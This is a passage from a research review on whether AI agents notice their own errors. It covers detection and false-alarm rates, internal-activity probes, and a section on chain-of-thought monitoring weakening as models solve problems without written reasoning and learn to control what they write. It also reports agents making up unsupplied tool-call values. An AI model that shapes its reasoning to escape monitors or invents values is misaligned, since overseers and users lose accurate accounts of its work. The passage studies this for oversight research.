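The same comparison applies to training. If reinforcement learning raises the rate at which an agent writes "wait" from 30% to 60% after both errors and correct steps, the agent repairs more errors but is no better at telling them from correct steps. This could happen if training amplifies a general habit of checking, such as the one Gandhi and colleagues taught with worked examples.

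Several studies give both rates, at least for single answers or single judgments. The percentages for Kumar and colleagues and for d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro are calculated from the counts or percentages they published.

| Study | Response counted | When something was wrong (%) | When nothing was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, after training on the task | Model judges that an action on a screen failed | 93.5 | 18.4 |
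| Kumar and colleagues, before SCoRe | Wrong answer becomes right, or right becomes wrong | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| Kumar and colleagues, after SCoRe | The same | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, mathematics | The same, after a cue to reconsider | 23.3 | 22.8 |
| Guo and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 Max | The same, within one reasoning record | 22.8 | 5.9 |

Only the first row measures detection directly, and its errors were artificial. In the other rows, the two columns don't measure quite the same thing, because any change spoils a right answer, but to fix a wrong answer the model also has to find the right one. Suppose a model changes 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, and a third of the changes to wrong answers succeed. It then fixes 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 20% of its right ones, although it is three times as likely to change a wrong answer. The equal rates in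 the forced second pass therefore don't prove that the model was guessing. It would help to report how often models change wrong answers, including changes to another wrong answer.

Evaluations of agents performing tasks usually omit one of the two rates. VABench and GUI-RobustEval report no false-alarm rate, and ReInBench records recognition only where annotators found an error. Annotators could measure the false-alarm rate on ReInBench's error-free stretches if they also marked every passage in which an agent claims to have found a mistake.

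### Signs of error inside the model

Probes trained on a model's internal activity can detect errors that the text doesn't mention. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A probe separated wrong reasoning from right with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The models' stated confidence differed little, averaging 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong and 4.87 when they were right.

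The probe already scored 0.79 at the first step of the reasoning, before any error appeared in the text, so it must have picked up something other than a mistake, perhaps that the problem was hard. To test whether the models use this signal, the researchers replaced the internal activity in wrong reasoning with activity from right reasoning. The output became incoherent and accuracy fell to zero. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the signal reflects errors but doesn't control them, because the intervention broke the model altogether.

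In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five versions of small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong one. To rule out differences in difficulty, they compared each case with the same problem containing the correct answer. A probe distinguished the two with a score above 0.98 for every model, but it was barely better than chance at predicting whether the planted error would lead to a wrong final answer. A model can evidently carry information about an error and still build on it. When Goel and colleagues used the probe as an alarm and told the model to recheck its work, about as many right answers became wrong as wrong answers were corrected.

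*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) applies this approach to agents that call software tools. In the paper's test, a simulated user leaves out part of a request, such as the date of a flight, and the agent often makes up a value instead of asking. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh added a small trainable component, the Latent Critic, that processes the same tokens through the model's own layers while the agent writes the call. The critic then names any value the user didn't supply, for example "ungrounded: date".

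With Qwen3-4B, the critic scored 0.966, compared with 0.915 for a separate model that read the text and 0.782 for an ordinary probe. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of correct calls, the critic caught 38.7% of the made-up values, while the text-reading model caught 28.3% and the probe 3.8%. The simple test requires both a false-alarm rate and a detection rate, but these rates describe the critic, and the agent itself had gone ahead with the calls.

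The agent's internal activity seems to contain some usable information about the gap in the request, but less than the critic's score suggests, and it is unclear how much. The critic was trained on thousands of labelled examples and altered the activity it read, so its training may have created part of what it detected. The ordinary probe, which read the unaltered activity, dropped from 0.782 to 0.616 on unfamiliar tools.

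The agent used the information better when it came in words. It recovered in 23.9% of cases after a message that only reported a blocked call, and in 37.0% when the message also named the made-up value. Most failures therefore persisted even after the agent was told exactly what was wrong. Similarly, models in AhaPro often failed to resolve conflicts they had noticed.

### When the agent writes nothing

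An agent that writes nothing about an error may still have noticed it, and this is becoming more likely as models learn to do more without written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people follow what AI systems are doing are weakening. One AISI test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the test solved problems that would take at most about six minutes.

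Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, attribute this partly to better base models and partly to some architectural changes. They also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The text may therefore become a less complete record as models improve.

A strong model can probably notice that three letters are in the wrong box without writing it down, since this takes far less work than solving a competition problem. This makes reasoning text less reliable for comparing models. In AhaPro, GPT-5.6 Sol's recorded reasoning averaged about 105 characters per puzzle, roughly a sentence or two, and 11.2% of its records showed it noticing a conflict. Kimi K3's reasoning averaged over 19,000 characters, and 78.3% of its records showed it noticing one. The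 gap may reflect how much each model writes more than how much it notices.

Comparisons of reasoning text before and after training have the same weakness. Wang, Gui and colleagues found that reasoning grew shorter during training in all eight settings they examined. An agent that stops writing "I clicked the wrong field" would appear to recognize fewer errors after training, even if it returned to the form just as reliably. Comparing its actions after errors with those after correct steps would show whether it still told the two apart, even if it wrote nothing.
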